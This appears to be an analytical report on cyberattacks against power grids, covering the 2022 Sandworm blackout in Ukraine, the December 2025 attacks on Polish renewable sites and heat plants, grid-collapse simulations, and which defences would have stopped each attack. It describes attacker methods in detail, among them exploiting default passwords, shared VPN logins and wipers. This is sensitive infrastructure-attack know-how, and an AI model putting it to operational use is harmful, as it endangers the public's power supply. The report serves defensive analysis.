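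Engineers use such lists to automate routine work, such as starting a sequence of actions with one click on a screen. The attackers didn't have to write a protocol module, as they had for both versions of Industroyer, because the SCADA server already translated commands into a protocol that the utility's RTUs accepted. They also benefited from an outdated version of the server's software, which accepted such lists by default. The manufacturer had changed that default in 2014.

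The attack combined features of the two earlier blackouts. The commands came from the utility's own system, as in 2015, but a script issued them, so the attackers didn't have to move a cursor on a remote screen.

The October attack also took less preparation. The intruders may have had access to the SCADA system for up to three months. One of their scripts is dated 23 September, which suggests to Proska and colleagues that the attackers went from first access to a finished tool in as little as two months. The blackout followed 17 days later, on 10 October. The whole intrusion lasted at least four months, about twice as long as the known part of the April one, so the attackers spent less time building the tool but not less time reaching the control room.

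### What the investigators could not recover

The attackers removed much of the evidence from the SCADA system, including the disc image, one of the scripts and the file that should contain the switching commands. Proska and colleagues therefore write that the attackers "likely" tripped the breakers. They infer this because the utility's command program ran and an unplanned outage followed. The inference is strong, since an intruder would have had little other reason to run that program at that moment, but nobody outside the attack knows how many breakers it opened or at which substations.

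The size of the blackout is also unknown. Mandiant did not publish the location, the duration or the number of people affected. Nathan Brubaker of Mandiant told The Record that the company could not separate the outage from everything else that happened that day, when missiles hit the same city and grid operators carried out emergency shutdowns lasting several hours. SC Media's *Ukraine’s power grid targeted by Sandworm hackers last year* says that the outage lasted less than a day.

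Two days later, the attackers released a new version of CaddyWiper in the office network. In April, the wipers were supposed to run around the time of the switching, when they could have delayed the recovery, but this one came too late for that. It also did not wipe the SCADA computer or its hypervisor, though these held the evidence that the attackers had been trying to erase by other means. Proska and colleagues suggest that different people or teams carried out the blackout and the wiping without coordinating well.

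Proska and colleagues also see a longer trend. The attacks of 2015 and 2016 included sabotage of backup power, converters and relays. Industroyer2 had no wiper of its own and no tool against relays, and in October the attackers did nothing in the control network beyond sending the commands, so they did little to stop the utility from restoring power. Proska and colleagues think the trend reflects the faster pace of wartime operations.

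### Why the commands looked normal

An unfamiliar program that sends commands to substations gives defenders several ways to detect it. Its file is new to the computer, and once analysts have a copy, antivirus companies can distribute a signature that identifies the same file elsewhere. The program also has to open its own connection to the RTU. Both versions of Industroyer first shut down the legitimate communication program, which a dispatcher could notice before any breaker moved.

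None of this applies when the SCADA server sends the command. The program belongs on that computer, and the RTU receives a correctly formatted message from the machine that normally sends it. Someone watching only the link to the substation would see the utility opening its own breakers, as utilities do every day. The utility can't block the program, because its dispatchers need it.

The abnormal events in October happened earlier, on the SCADA computer itself, when a disc appeared in a drive and a script started a program that engineers may seldom start that way. The computer's antivirus logs recorded the scripts, which helped Mandiant reconstruct the attack. A power company could have spotted these events only if somebody was collecting records from that computer and knew what its engineers normally did there. John Hultquist, Mandiant's chief analyst, said in Dark Reading's *Sandworm Cyberattackers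 Down Ukrainian Power Grid During Missile Strikes* that defenders would not be able to search for this method "en masse" with signatures.

Salazar and colleagues see the change as a response to better defences, since a utility that has learned to spot foreign programs may still trust its own. That may be right, but faster preparation would be enough to explain the change. The concealment helps only until the breakers open and the blackout reveals that something is wrong, though on a day of missile strikes the staff might well have looked for another cause first.

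### Beside the missiles

On the day of the October blackout, Russia fired 84 cruise missiles and made 24 drone attacks on 20 Ukrainian cities, according to Dark Reading. Twelve days later, another wave of about 36 missiles left at least 1.5 million people without power, even though Ukraine intercepted most of them (Verbyany, 2022, *Russia launches ‘massive attack’ on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure after failures on battlefield*). Strikes in March 2024 again cut off 1.5 million people and killed at least five, according to UN News (*UN officials outraged at Russian strikes on Ukraine’s energy plants*). By comparison, the 2015 attack on the oblenergos cut off about 225,000 customers.

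If the April attack had done everything Safarov feared, it would have cut power to about as many homes as one of these missile waves. But missiles also wreck transformers and power stations, which leaves the grid short of power for months. Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2026) reported in February that hourly outage schedules were in force nationwide.

The length of a single blackout is a poorer guide. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia hits Ukraine’s energy grid* reports that strikes blacked out the entire Zaporizhzhia region in January 2026 and that crews restored power in under seven hours. That is close to the three to six hours it took in 2015.

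One conclusion is that cyberattacks add very little once a country is prepared to bomb its enemy's grid. The October attack supports this, since it took at least four months and its effect was too small beside the day's other damage for investigators to measure. The Record describes most other cyberattacks on the Ukrainian energy sector that autumn as unsophisticated and without significant effect. Hultquist objects that Ukraine's defences deserve some of the credit, and that the same pressure on the networks of a decade earlier would have had very different results. The April attack supports his point about defences, since the malware was in place and the defenders stopped it. But his objection only explains why the attacks achieved little, so it doesn't contradict the conclusion that they added little to the bombing.

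The other view is that the attackers wanted something that missiles do not provide. Hultquist told CyberScoop, as SC Media reports, that there was little evidence of a practical military need for the October attack and that its purpose was psychological. This explains blackouts in general better than it explains this one. The missiles were already frightening people in the city, who had no way to know that hackers had caused their outage. Mandiant's account appeared 13 months later.

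Another possible purpose was to worsen the effects of the missile strikes. An attack could cut power to districts that the missiles had missed, or add confusion as operators worked out what had been hit. The outage could also last longer than in peacetime, because crews have to reach the substations to restore power by hand. In April 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Energy reported that crews in the Sumy region could not begin repairs because of the danger. The October timing fits this purpose, since the tool may have been ready weeks before the attackers used it. But Proska and colleagues say they lack the evidence to link the outage to the strikes.

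### Attempts after 2022

The evidence for a link is better in later campaigns, though it consists mainly of statements by Ukrainian agencies about what the attackers intended.

In September 2023, a different Russian military hacking group, APT28 (also called Fancy Bear), emailed a critical energy facility a link to a malicious archive. CERT-UA said it prevented the intrusion, according to Industrial Cyber's *Ukraine's CERT discloses cyberattack on critical energy infrastructure by APT28 hacker group*. Because the attack stopped at the first stage, it gives little evidence of whether the group could have operated a breaker.

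Sandworm attempted a much broader attack in March 2024, targeting energy, water and heating companies in ten regions. Kyiv Post put the number of companies at a dozen, while SC Media's *Ukraine critical infrastructure subjected to Sandworm attacks* put it at nearly 20. The attackers compromised at least three supply chains, so the companies received malicious software through their suppliers. CERT-UA concluded that the attackers ultimately planned to disable equipment and add to the damage from that spring's missile attacks, which included strikes that cut off power to 1.5 million people. This is the clearest statement that the cyberattacks and missile attacks had a combined purpose.

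By the first half of 2025, SSSCIP was describing cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as systematic. The best-known attack of that period hit the national railway, Ukrzaliznytsia, in March. The agency attributes that attack and several others to Sandworm, and says the group carried out some of them to increase the effects of physical strikes.

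## December 2025: an attack on many small power sites in Poland

On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, but no customer lost power. They broke into the small sites themselves, whereas the intruders in the 2015 Ukrainian attack had worked through control rooms that each ran several substations.

The main source is the *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published on 30 January 2026 by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer emergency teams. On the same day as the attacks on the small power sites, the attackers also hit a large combined heat and power plant and a manufacturing company. CERT Polska concludes that one group carried out all the attacks. It compares them to arson because the attackers only destroyed things and demanded no ransom.

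### The substation beside a wind farm

A wind or solar farm feeds power into the distribution grid through its own substation, which normally has no staff. An RTU there communicates with the distributor's SCADA system. Maintenance companies log in remotely through a combined firewall and VPN device.

The attackers got in through this device. At every affected farm, its login page was open to the internet and required only a user name and password. CERT Polska could not establish how the attackers first gained access to the devices. The attackers reset all of them on the day, which erased most of the evidence. Some of the devices had contained serious flaws for long periods. Companies in the industry also commonly reuse accounts and passwords at several facilities, so one stolen login could have opened many sites.

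Once inside, the attackers mostly relied on default passwords that nobody had changed.

| Device | Where the attackers damaged it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| RTU | Farms using either of two makers' models | Loaded corrupt firmware on one maker's units and deleted the files on the other's |
| Converter for the link to the distributor | Every farm | Reset it, changed its password and gave it an unreachable network address |
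| Protective relay | Two cases | Deleted files it needs to run, so that it shut down and could not restart |
| Operator console | Some farms | Ran a wiper |

The attackers did not damage the consoles whose administrator password differed from the usual one, because they tried to guess the password and failed.

The attackers had prepared for at least three weeks. On 8 December they changed settings on a console so that they could run programs on it remotely. The corrupt firmware came from a version that none of the farms used, so they probably obtained it somewhere else. On the day of the attack they seem to have at least partly relied on a script. It worked through the devices at a site in order of network address and stopped if it failed at one.

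### Why the farms kept generating

Without working RTUs, the distributors could not monitor the farms or send them commands. The farms kept generating power because their breakers stayed closed and wind turbines can run without constant commands from the distributor.

The attackers in Poland ruined communication devices, as in 2015, but did not open breakers first. They also gave up an obvious way to disconnect the farms remotely when they destroyed the RTUs. CERT Polska believes the attackers' access would have allowed them to disrupt generation.

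The Record's *Cyberattack on Poland’s power grid hit around 30 facilities, new report says* quotes Dragos as unsure whether the attackers tried to send operating commands or only set out to disable communications. SecurityBuzz's *Poland Grid Hack Signals Shift in Cyberwarfare Strategy* describes the attack as a deliberate test of the grid's weak points. That is hard to reconcile with the damage, since attackers who wanted to use their access again would be unlikely to wreck equipment at 30 sites and alert every owner. Dragos also points out that controlling such systems takes detailed knowledge of how each one is set up. Perhaps the attackers lacked the knowledge to operate the farms' equipment, though they were able to break it.

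### The two heat and power plants

The large plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska found signs of intruders there dating from March 2025, but it could not confirm that the same group was active in the spring and in December. The intruders took screenshots, looked through machines with "scada" in their names and stole the network's database of accounts.

On 29 December the attackers tried to erase the plant's computers with a wiper called DynoWiper. The plant's security software had placed decoy files on the machines and stopped any program that began to alter them, which halted the wiper on more than 100 computers. According to *DynoWiper update* by ESET, which made the security software, the attackers rebuilt the wiper twice that day and probably failed each time.

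Zero Day's *Cyberattack Targeting Poland's Energy Grid Used a Wiper* reports that the wiper targeted office systems that would have helped with recovery from an outage, not the systems that control the grid. It therefore would not have stopped the plant directly. The Record reports that Polish officials nevertheless said the attack could have cut electricity to as many as half a million people. That number is close to the plant's count of heat customers, so someone may have reported a heat figure as an electricity figure.

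The attack went further at a second, smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The attackers stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system there, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026. The shutdown interrupted the plant's combined production of heat and electricity, so the January finding that generation continued holds only for the wind and solar farms.

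The attackers reached the heat and power plant from a wind farm. Wind farms often communicate with their distributor over a private mobile network, which is separate from the public internet and requires the distributor's SIM cards. The attackers moved from the farm's firewall to its mobile router and then onto this network, where a configuration mistake let any device contact any other. They searched the network from 18 December and found a controller at the plant that still had its default password. The controller was also connected to the plant's own control network.

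The attackers studied the plant for a week. On the morning of December 29, they switched the controllers that ran its machinery into stop mode and locked them with a password. The staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups while the attackers were still in the network. The outage was short, and no customers lost heat or electricity.

The plant at first blamed a contractor whose engineers were doing maintenance, and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks. Otherwise, the incident might have remained on record as a contractor's error. Other small attacks may have gone unrecognised for the same reason.

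Polish distributors had tried to prevent an intruder from moving from a farm into their networks. They required their SCADA systems to communicate with the farms' RTUs over a serial link, which carries little except the industrial protocol. Neither of CERT Polska's reports describes an intrusion into a distributor's control room, so the rule may have worked. But it did not cover the router's administration page or separate one site on the mobile network from another.

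### The dispute over the attackers

Every suspect named so far is a Russian group. CERT Polska points to a group called Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which The Hacker News (2026) links to Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. ESET attributes DynoWiper, with medium confidence, to Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence group. *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* names, with moderate confidence, Electrum, which is Dragos' label for a group that overlaps with Sandworm. SecurityBuzz wrongly reports that CERT Polska also blamed Electrum.

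CERT Polska traced the hacked servers and routers the attackers had connected through, and found that they largely matched a network that Cisco and the FBI had linked to a group called Static Tundra. The group was known for its interest in the energy sector, but nobody had publicly described a destructive attack by it before.

ESET found that DynoWiper skips certain folders and treats large and small files differently, as does a wiper it had seen the month before at a Ukrainian financial institution and confidently attributes to Sandworm. The attackers also spread DynoWiper through the Windows feature that applies settings to every computer in an organisation, a method Sandworm often uses. ESET knows of no other group that has recently used wipers against targets in the European Union. However, it notes that Sandworm had usually tried to conceal its operations in Poland.

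CERT Polska also saw similarities to Sandworm's tools but considered them too general to identify the group. The wiper used against the manufacturing company did not help identify the attackers either, because a language model had probably written most of it and it had no distinctive features.

The two attributions could both be right. ESET attributes only the wiping to Sandworm and allows that another group may have broken in first, a kind of handover it confirmed in Ukraine in 2025. But the servers and routers that CERT Polska links to Static Tundra were also used to deploy the wiper and damage server disks, which does not fit very well with one group breaking in and the other doing the damage. Sandworm would have had to use the other group's network or supply it with the malware. CERT Polska's evidence covers more of the attack, but hacked routers are weaker proof of identity than they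 may seem, because more than one group can use them.

### How separate sites fail together

A grid that draws power from many small sites should be harder to attack than one that depends on a few large ones, but only if the sites fail separately. In that case, an intruder has to break into each site, and each break-in achieves little.

Suppose each of 30 farms has a one-in-ten chance of a break-in each year. If the chances are independent, intruders enter three farms in an average year, and the probability that they enter all 30 is 0.1³⁰, which is effectively zero. If one password opens all 30, the average is still three a year, but intruders enter every farm in one year out of ten, on average, and none in the other nine. The owner of a single farm faces the same risk in both cases, but the grid operator faces a very different one.

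The Polish farms were much closer to the second case. They all had the same type of firewall with the same weak login, and they all had converters with default passwords. Dragos gives several reasons why small sites tend to be alike and poorly defended. Developers build them on tight budgets, often to a standard design, and maintenance companies need remote access because the sites are scattered. Many are also too small to fall under security regulations written for large power stations. In Cyber Daily's *It could happen here* (2026), Josh Hanrahan of Dragos said that reusing a configuration lets an intruder scale up an attack significantly.

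The private mobile network was another shared weakness, which changing the farms' passwords would not have fixed. One badly protected site could expose others with different owners and equipment. CERT Polska surveyed organisations with such networks and found that the same misconfiguration was common in Poland. It believes the problem is also widespread abroad.

Shared weaknesses made it easy to reach many sites, but the attack still had to work at each one. Consoles with unusual passwords were not damaged, and a script written for one type of RTU does not work on another. Operating equipment takes more knowledge than breaking it, and at the second heat and power plant the attackers needed a week of study to stop a single installation.

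### Losing every site at once

Disconnecting a wind farm does not necessarily cut off customers, because other power stations can replace its output. A blackout would follow only if the grid lost more generation than the remaining stations could replace in time.

The affected sites had a combined capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, or roughly 5 percent of Poland's output, according to ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* (2026). That is about nine times the load the Ukrainian distributors lost in 2015. But capacity is the most the sites can generate. Solar farms produce little in late December and nothing at night, so the sites were probably generating well below 1.2 gigawatts on the 29th.

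CERT Polska reports that losing all 30 farms would not have affected the stability of the Polish power system under the conditions at the time, but it doesn't publish the calculation. The estimate doesn't cover the heat and power plants.

SecurityBuzz, however, argues that the same loss of generation could have cascaded during extreme weather, at peak demand or after other equipment failures. A sudden loss of generation lowers the grid's frequency, the rate at which its current alternates. The heavy spinning generators in conventional power stations slow this fall through their inertia, which gives other stations time to respond. Wind and solar farms provide little inertia.

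Poland had freezing weather and snowstorms that day, and SecurityBuzz itself describes December as a time of peak demand, so CERT Polska's estimate already includes some of these difficult conditions. A larger attack is the stronger concern. The affected sites averaged about 40 megawatts each, so 300 similar ones would have a capacity of 12 gigawatts, half the national output that ThaiCERT's percentage implies. No source estimates how many Polish sites had the same weaknesses.

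The effect of such an attack also depends on a country's mix of power stations. Cyber Daily calls Poland lucky because coal and lignite supply more than half of its electricity and renewables only about a quarter. In Australia's main electricity market, renewables met 51 percent of demand in the last quarter of 2025, and Hanrahan warns that a similar attack there might turn out differently. His warning is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how much generation an attacker would have to disconnect.

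An incident in Britain gives some evidence of what happens when attackers do stop a small generator. In July 2026 a cyberattack shut down a small generator there for four days, according to SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days*, which relies mostly on a single newspaper report. The British government said the wider energy system was never at risk, according to The Irish Times' *Iran linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). Press reports blamed hackers linked to Iran, but officials have not confirmed this in any detail.

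The British grid could easily do without one small generator, even for four days, but Phil Tonkin of Dragos warned that attackers can often repeat such an attack at many sites. Whether they could repeat this one depends on what equipment they used to get in. Neither that equipment nor the type of power plant is publicly known, according to Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026).

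## How much of a grid one compromised control room can switch off

The attackers in Poland had to damage the wind and solar farms one site at a time. An intruder in a control room can open every breaker that the dispatchers there can open, so the harm from one break-in depends on how many breakers they control. The reach of a login or console is the set of breakers it is allowed to operate.

In the 2015 attack, a typical console switched off only a small part of the grid. Whitehead and colleagues counted 17 dispatch centres, which on average each accounted for about three substations, 13,000 customers and 8 megawatts of lost load. The oblenergos had centralized their switching enough for one console to operate several substations, but no console controlled the whole country's grid.

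### Logins, consoles and servers

If an administrator's login works at every console in a company, an intruder who steals it can operate all the equipment those consoles control, rather than just one console's share. At Kyivoblenergo, the intruders connected their own copy of the DMS client to the company's server, so what they could switch off depended on their account's permissions on that server. According to ICS-CERT, the attacks affected both central and regional facilities, but the published reports don't show how much any particular login could control.

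An attacker can control more equipment from the computers behind the consoles than from the consoles themselves. *Procedural Generation of Communication Networks in Power Systems* (2024) describes the usual SCADA layout as flat, with every RTU connected to the server through one computer, the communication front end. An attacker who took over the front end could intercept, alter or issue any command, despite limits on what each dispatcher may do at a console. Taking over an RTU would give the attacker control of only the equipment in its substation.

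Companies also differ in size. Salazar and colleagues mention two North American transmission companies, one with 582 substations and one with 1,200. If a single control room could operate all 1,200, it would reach about 400 times as many substations as the average Ukrainian dispatch centre did.

### Simulating an intruder with a whole company's breakers

Salazar and colleagues simulated such a case on a model that approximates a real regional grid in North America. The model has more than 5,000 nodes, the points where lines, power stations and customers' supplies connect. Its data include the owner of each line and substation, so the researchers could test what happens when an intruder takes over one company's control room and disconnects some or all of that company's equipment.

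The wider grid was likely to survive if the intruder disconnected about 100 devices or fewer, and would most likely collapse completely if the intruder disconnected more than 200. A device here is something a breaker can disconnect, such as a line or a transformer, so the number of breakers may not be exactly the same. The figures assume that the intruder ignores what each device does. Salazar and colleagues don't give probabilities for these outcomes or say what happens between 100 and 200 devices.

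"Survive" here means that the rest of the grid keeps running. Customers who depend on the disconnected equipment would still lose power, and there could be far more of them than in 2015. But engineers would not have to restart the whole grid, which can take days.

The simulation uses a program from *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. The program first calculates how the speed of each generator changes in the seconds after a disturbance. If the grid settles, the program calculates the current in each line and the voltage at each node, then works out which protective relays would trip and when. It disconnects whatever would trip first and repeats the process. A run ends when nothing more trips, or when the program can't find a solution, which the researchers count as a blackout.

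The timing matters because a relay on an overloaded line doesn't trip at once. The program uses a standard formula for the delay in seconds:

T = 0.14 × k ÷ ((I ÷ S)^0.02 − 1)

I is the current, S is the current at which the relay starts to respond, and k is a setting. Huang and colleagues set S at twice the line's normal limit and k at 0.05. A current 10 percent above S trips the line after about 3.7 seconds, and a current of twice S trips it after half a second. Models that remove every overloaded line immediately can show a cascade where a real grid would keep running.

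The program also includes load shedding, in which relays automatically disconnect selected customers when a shortage of generation lowers the grid's frequency. Huang and colleagues simulated a sudden 15 percent rise in demand on a grid with nine nodes. The grid blacked out when they left out load shedding. When they included it, the grid disconnected 15 percent of its demand and stabilised.

### How far to trust 100 and 200

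Transmission operators have to run their grids so that they keep working after losing any one line or generator, a rule known as N-1. Nobody designs a grid to lose 100 devices at once, so whether it keeps working after that depends on its spare capacity and automatic protection, which vary from grid to grid and from day to day.

The simulation covers only one grid, and outsiders can't repeat it because the grid's operator required the researchers to keep its name and layout confidential. Huang and colleagues give 1 percent of the grid's load as 822.7 megawatts, so the total is about 82 gigawatts, four times Ukraine's average load in December 2015. A smaller grid might collapse after losing fewer devices.

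Counting a failed calculation as a blackout is reasonable, but a calculation can fail for purely numerical reasons. The model also assumes the intruder's switching happens all at once. At the 2015 pace of nearly one substation a minute, dispatchers and automatic controls would have had some time to respond between one substation and the next.

The number of devices an intruder controls is a rough measure of how large a blackout they can cause. In some simulation runs, the intruder opened every breaker a company had, but no wider blackout followed because the grid lost about as much generation as demand and the rest stayed in balance.

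Newer studies don't test the two figures, but they help show whether a grid has a tipping point. *GRID-MRI* (Ortega Romero and Zografopoulos, 2026) found a clear tipping point when it modelled attacks inspired by the one in Poland on a standard 39-node test grid with nine solar plants added. The grid easily survived the loss of one 190-megawatt plant. It collapsed when six plants totalling 1,115 megawatts disconnected, and collapsed sooner when all nine did.

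They also simulated the loss of each plant separately and added up the effects. The sum predicted that the grid would stay stable. In the simulations, losing the plants together did 3.7 times as much damage as the sum for six plants and 4.1 times as much for nine, measured as the equivalent time without any normal performance.

This is better evidence for a tipping point than for any particular number. The six plants supplied about 15 percent of the test grid's demand, a very large share. Ortega Romero and Zografopoulos also do not describe any load shedding in their model. The frequency fell to 58.8 hertz in the six-plant case. By then, relays in Huang and colleagues' load-shedding program would already have disconnected 15 percent of demand, which might have saved the grid.

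*Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2025) also reports a threshold, in a model of Great Britain's transmission network. The network withstood large sudden imbalances up to a critical size and lost stability beyond it, although batteries of the right size in the right places could help. *Grid Trouble in Paradise* (2026), a study of solar inverters and similar small devices on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, found that the harm rose smoothly, with no sharp threshold, as the attacker controlled a larger share of the devices. Unacceptably low voltage first appeared at 40 percent. These results are compatible, because voltage can get steadily worse in parts of a network long before the whole grid collapses.

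Megawatts are a better unit than devices for comparing grids. Myrén, Afzal and Asplund (2025) report in *The Dark Side of Flexibility* that the Nordic grid has to withstand the sudden loss of its largest generator, up to 1,450 megawatts. In April 2023 it lost 2,130 megawatts, almost half as much again, after a maintenance failure. The frequency fell from about 50 to 49.3 hertz within eight seconds, and reserves restored it without any customers being disconnected. The load lost in Ukraine in 2015 was less than a tenth of the 1,450 megawatts the Nordic grid is designed to withstand.

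The attacker's knowledge also matters. Huang and colleagues modeled a different kind of attack in 2019, in which hacked household appliances suddenly change their demand, and found that existing protections prevented a full blackout. Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah later challenged that result in *MaDIoT 2.0* by assuming a more capable attacker. Cardenas worked on both papers and on the 2024 simulation. Together, these studies suggest that losing many parts of a grid at once can be much worse than the sum of the separate losses. It would be a mistake to treat 100 devices as a safe limit for another grid.

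### Dividing 200 breakers among four consoles

If large losses are disproportionately harmful, a utility can reduce the danger by having each console control fewer breakers. Suppose a utility has 200 remotely operated breakers and an intruder has a one-in-ten chance of compromising any given console. The utility can put all 200 breakers under one console or put 50 under each of four consoles.

The expected loss is the same in both cases. One console gives 0.1 × 200 = 20 breakers, and four give 4 × 0.1 × 50 = 20. But the losses come in different sizes. If the four compromises are independent, the probabilities are:

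| Consoles compromised | Breakers lost | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6561 |
| One | 50 | 0.2916 |
| Two | 100 | 0.0486 |
| Three | 150 | 0.0036 |
| Four | 200 | 0.0001 |

The chance of losing all 200 breakers falls from 0.1 to 0.0001. The chance of losing at least some breakers rises from 0.1 to about 0.34, so the company would have more than three times as many incidents, nearly all of them small. If the grid can tolerate the loss of 100 breakers, the chance of losing more than that falls from 0.1 to 0.0037.

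Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse one big loss is than several small ones. If the total harm is just the sum of the harm from each breaker, the company gains nothing on average. But suppose losing all 200 breakers at once is four times as bad as losing four groups of 50 separately, roughly the ratio that Ortega Romero and Zografopoulos found. If losing 50 breakers counts as one unit of harm, losing all 200 counts as 16. The single console then has an expected harm of 0.1 × 16 = 1.6 units, compared with about 0.4 for the four consoles together.

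Even without a collapse, the harm from an attack can grow faster than the number of substations switched off, because repair crews have to cover more sites. In Idaho National Laboratory's *Baltavia Substation Power Outage* (2020), a training case about a fictional country, a visit to a substation takes at least three hours and the utility has few crews. If it had ten crews and each visit took three hours, they could restore ten substations in three hours, for a total of 30 substation-hours without power. With 50 substations, the last ten would wait 15 hours and the total would be 450 substation-hours, 15 times the outage for five times as many substations. The laboratory scores an attack's breadth separately from its duration because a wider attack takes more people and money to repair.

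### When the consoles share a weakness

The figure of 0.0001 holds only if the four consoles are independent of one another. If one password opens all four, the company is no safer than it was at the start. The Polish sites also had this problem.

Even a much smaller overlap greatly raises the chance that an intruder compromises all four consoles. Suppose each console still has a one-in-ten chance of compromise, but 1 percent of the time an intruder finds a shared route into all four.

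| Arrangement | Expected loss | Chance of losing all 200 | Chance of losing some |
|---|---|---|---|
| One console | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Four independent consoles | 20 | 0.0001 | 0.34 |
| Four consoles, 1 percent chance of a shared route | 20 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Four consoles, one password | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A total loss is about 100 times as likely with the shared route as with independent consoles. The company still does better than with one console, but it loses most of the benefit of dividing the breakers and faces nearly as many small incidents. After that first division, it would gain far more from finding and closing shared routes than from dividing the breakers again.

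The 2015 attack shows that nominally separate control rooms may do little to contain an intruder. If each of the 17 dispatch centres known to have been compromised had been an independent target with a one-in-ten chance of compromise, the chance of an intruder compromising all of them would have been 0.1¹⁷. That overstates the case, because nobody has published how many centres the intruders failed to enter. Still, so many successes at three companies on one afternoon are hard to explain without shared routes. ICS-CERT warns that connected systems trust one another in advance, so a single compromise can give an intruder access to much more. The companies used three different DMS products, but this gave them little protection because all three accepted a stolen password over the VPN.

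One attack can affect organisations with separate control rooms if they share a supplier. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) describes companies that operate electricity meters and pass control signals to equipment on customers' premises. An attacker might have to break into each company's network separately, but where several companies use the same provider's online software, a single compromised point in the network may be enough.

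*Graph-based Impact Analysis of Cyber-Attacks on Behind-the-Meter Infrastructure* (2025) measures reach in a similar way, but for a manufacturer's central server rather than a control room. It models a network with 7,823 households and counts everything the server can adjust, such as batteries and heat pumps, as exposed if the server is compromised. One such server may reach devices across several utilities' areas.

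Myrén and colleagues see the same risk in aggregators, companies that adjust hundreds or thousands of such devices to help balance the grid. They cite a forecast that Sweden's flexible equipment would total 1,747 megawatts in 2025 and 8,000 by 2030. An attacker would need about four-fifths of the 2025 total, but less than a fifth of the 2030 total, to match the 1,450 megawatts that the Nordic grid has to withstand.

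### The case for fewer control rooms

Salazar and colleagues propose that utilities plan as if an intruder has taken over a control room, for instance by dividing substations among smaller control rooms with separate privileges. They didn't simulate this arrangement. The calculation above gives every console the same one-in-ten risk, but four small control rooms may be harder to protect than one large one.

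Whitehead and colleagues draw almost the opposite lesson from 2015. They argue that the Ukrainian companies should have limited control to a few servers and workstations, which would have given the intruders fewer ways in and sped up the response. With 17 dispatch centres, each company had many consoles to secure and many places where an intruder might go unnoticed.

Control networks carry few kinds of traffic, so unusual messages are easier to spot, but only if somebody is looking. ICS-CERT found that one of the six organisations its team interviewed followed its recommended practices for monitoring control networks, and that this organisation was not among the three that lost power. This is weak evidence at best that monitoring helped, because three of the six kept their power, and the one with good monitoring had an even chance of being among them by luck.

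Staffing is a stronger argument for central switching, but it only justifies central monitoring. Keeping a security analyst on duty around the clock takes four people, so covering all 17 centres would take 68, and few regional distributors could hire that many. One central team could monitor all 17 remotely with far fewer. ICS-CERT recommends devices that physically allow data to flow in only one direction, which would let the team see every control room's traffic without being able to send commands to any of them.

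If better protection halves the risk to a single console, from 0.1 to 0.05, its expected loss falls to 10 breakers, half that of the four weaker consoles. But its chance of losing all 200 is still five times that of four consoles with a 1 percent chance of being compromised together through a shared route. A distributor whose worst case is a few hours of local outages could sensibly choose the single, better-protected console. For a transmission company whose breakers could black out a whole region, the rare total loss matters more, so the argument for dividing control is much stronger.

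Central control also speeds up restoration, at least when the control system is still usable. Dividing control loses some of that speed, because a dispatcher may have to wait for another control room. If an intruder disabled one of four control rooms, a neighbouring room could restore the affected customers remotely only if it had authority over the same breakers. That authority would also let an intruder in the neighbouring room switch off more customers. A company could keep the extra authority disabled until an emergency, but an intruder might try to enable it.

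Whitehead and colleagues want fewer machines that can send commands, while Salazar and colleagues want each control room to control less of the grid. A utility could do both by keeping a small number of closely watched consoles and limiting each operator to one area. The areas would also need separate servers, front ends and administrator accounts, so that an intruder who reached the systems behind the consoles couldn't bypass that limit. This separation costs more than changing console permissions, and it gives up part of the saving that led utilities to centralize.

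## Which defences would have stopped the attacks

No single defence would have stopped both attacks. In 2015 the attackers logged in with stolen passwords and used the companies' own software, so stricter login checks and a quick way to disconnect intruders would have helped most. In 2016 the attackers' own program opened the breakers on a timer from inside the control network. To stop it, Ukrenergo would have had to notice the intruders beforehand or keep unknown programs from running.

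The table gives the probable effect of eight common defences, assuming the utility had set each one up properly.

| Defence | Effect on the 2015 attack | Effect on the 2016 attack | How an attacker could adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second login factor | Blocks VPN logins with only a stolen password | May block entry to the control network, but not malware already there | Use a supplier's connection or a session that is already open |
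| Separate credentials for the control network | Makes office passwords useless there | Probably the same | Capture control-network passwords as staff type them |
| One-way links | Block remote switching if no two-way link remains | Keep the intruders out on the same condition | Bring malware in on a laptop or through a supplier |
| Monitoring of accounts and traffic | Gives weeks of warning | Gives up to 16 days of warning | Use existing accounts and work slowly |
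| Approved-program lists | Block BlackEnergy and KillDisk, but not the switching | Block Industroyer, unless the intruders change the list | Use programs already on the list |
| Limits on each operator's area | Reduce the breakers each login or console can open | None, because the malware bypassed the consoles | Take over more consoles or the server behind them |
| Authenticated commands | None, because the commands came from the real system | Block commands from a computer without a valid key | Work from a computer that has one |
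| Rehearsed way to cut remote access | Ends the switching sooner | None, because the malware needed no connection | Place timed malware inside beforehand |

Whitehead and colleagues, who work for a company that sells grid equipment and security technology, say their recommendations "would have protected the Ukraine control system". E-ISAC and SANS are more cautious. They assume that attackers will change their methods, so for each defence they describe how attackers would probably respond. Their approach is more realistic, because the 2016 attack got round several measures that would have worked in 2015.

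### Logins and links

For remote logins, ICS-CERT recommends adding a second factor that a thief can't easily steal along with the password, such as a device the employee carries. A certificate file on the same computer doesn't qualify.

This would probably have done more than any other single measure to prevent the 2015 blackout, because the intruders needed remote access throughout the switching. It might not have kept them out completely. Whitehead and colleagues write that the intruders entered through backdoors on control-room workstations, and a backdoor that connects outwards doesn't have to pass the VPN's login page. E-ISAC and SANS also expect attackers to look for standing connections from trusted suppliers, or for support staff whose computers are on the VPN and the internet at the same time.

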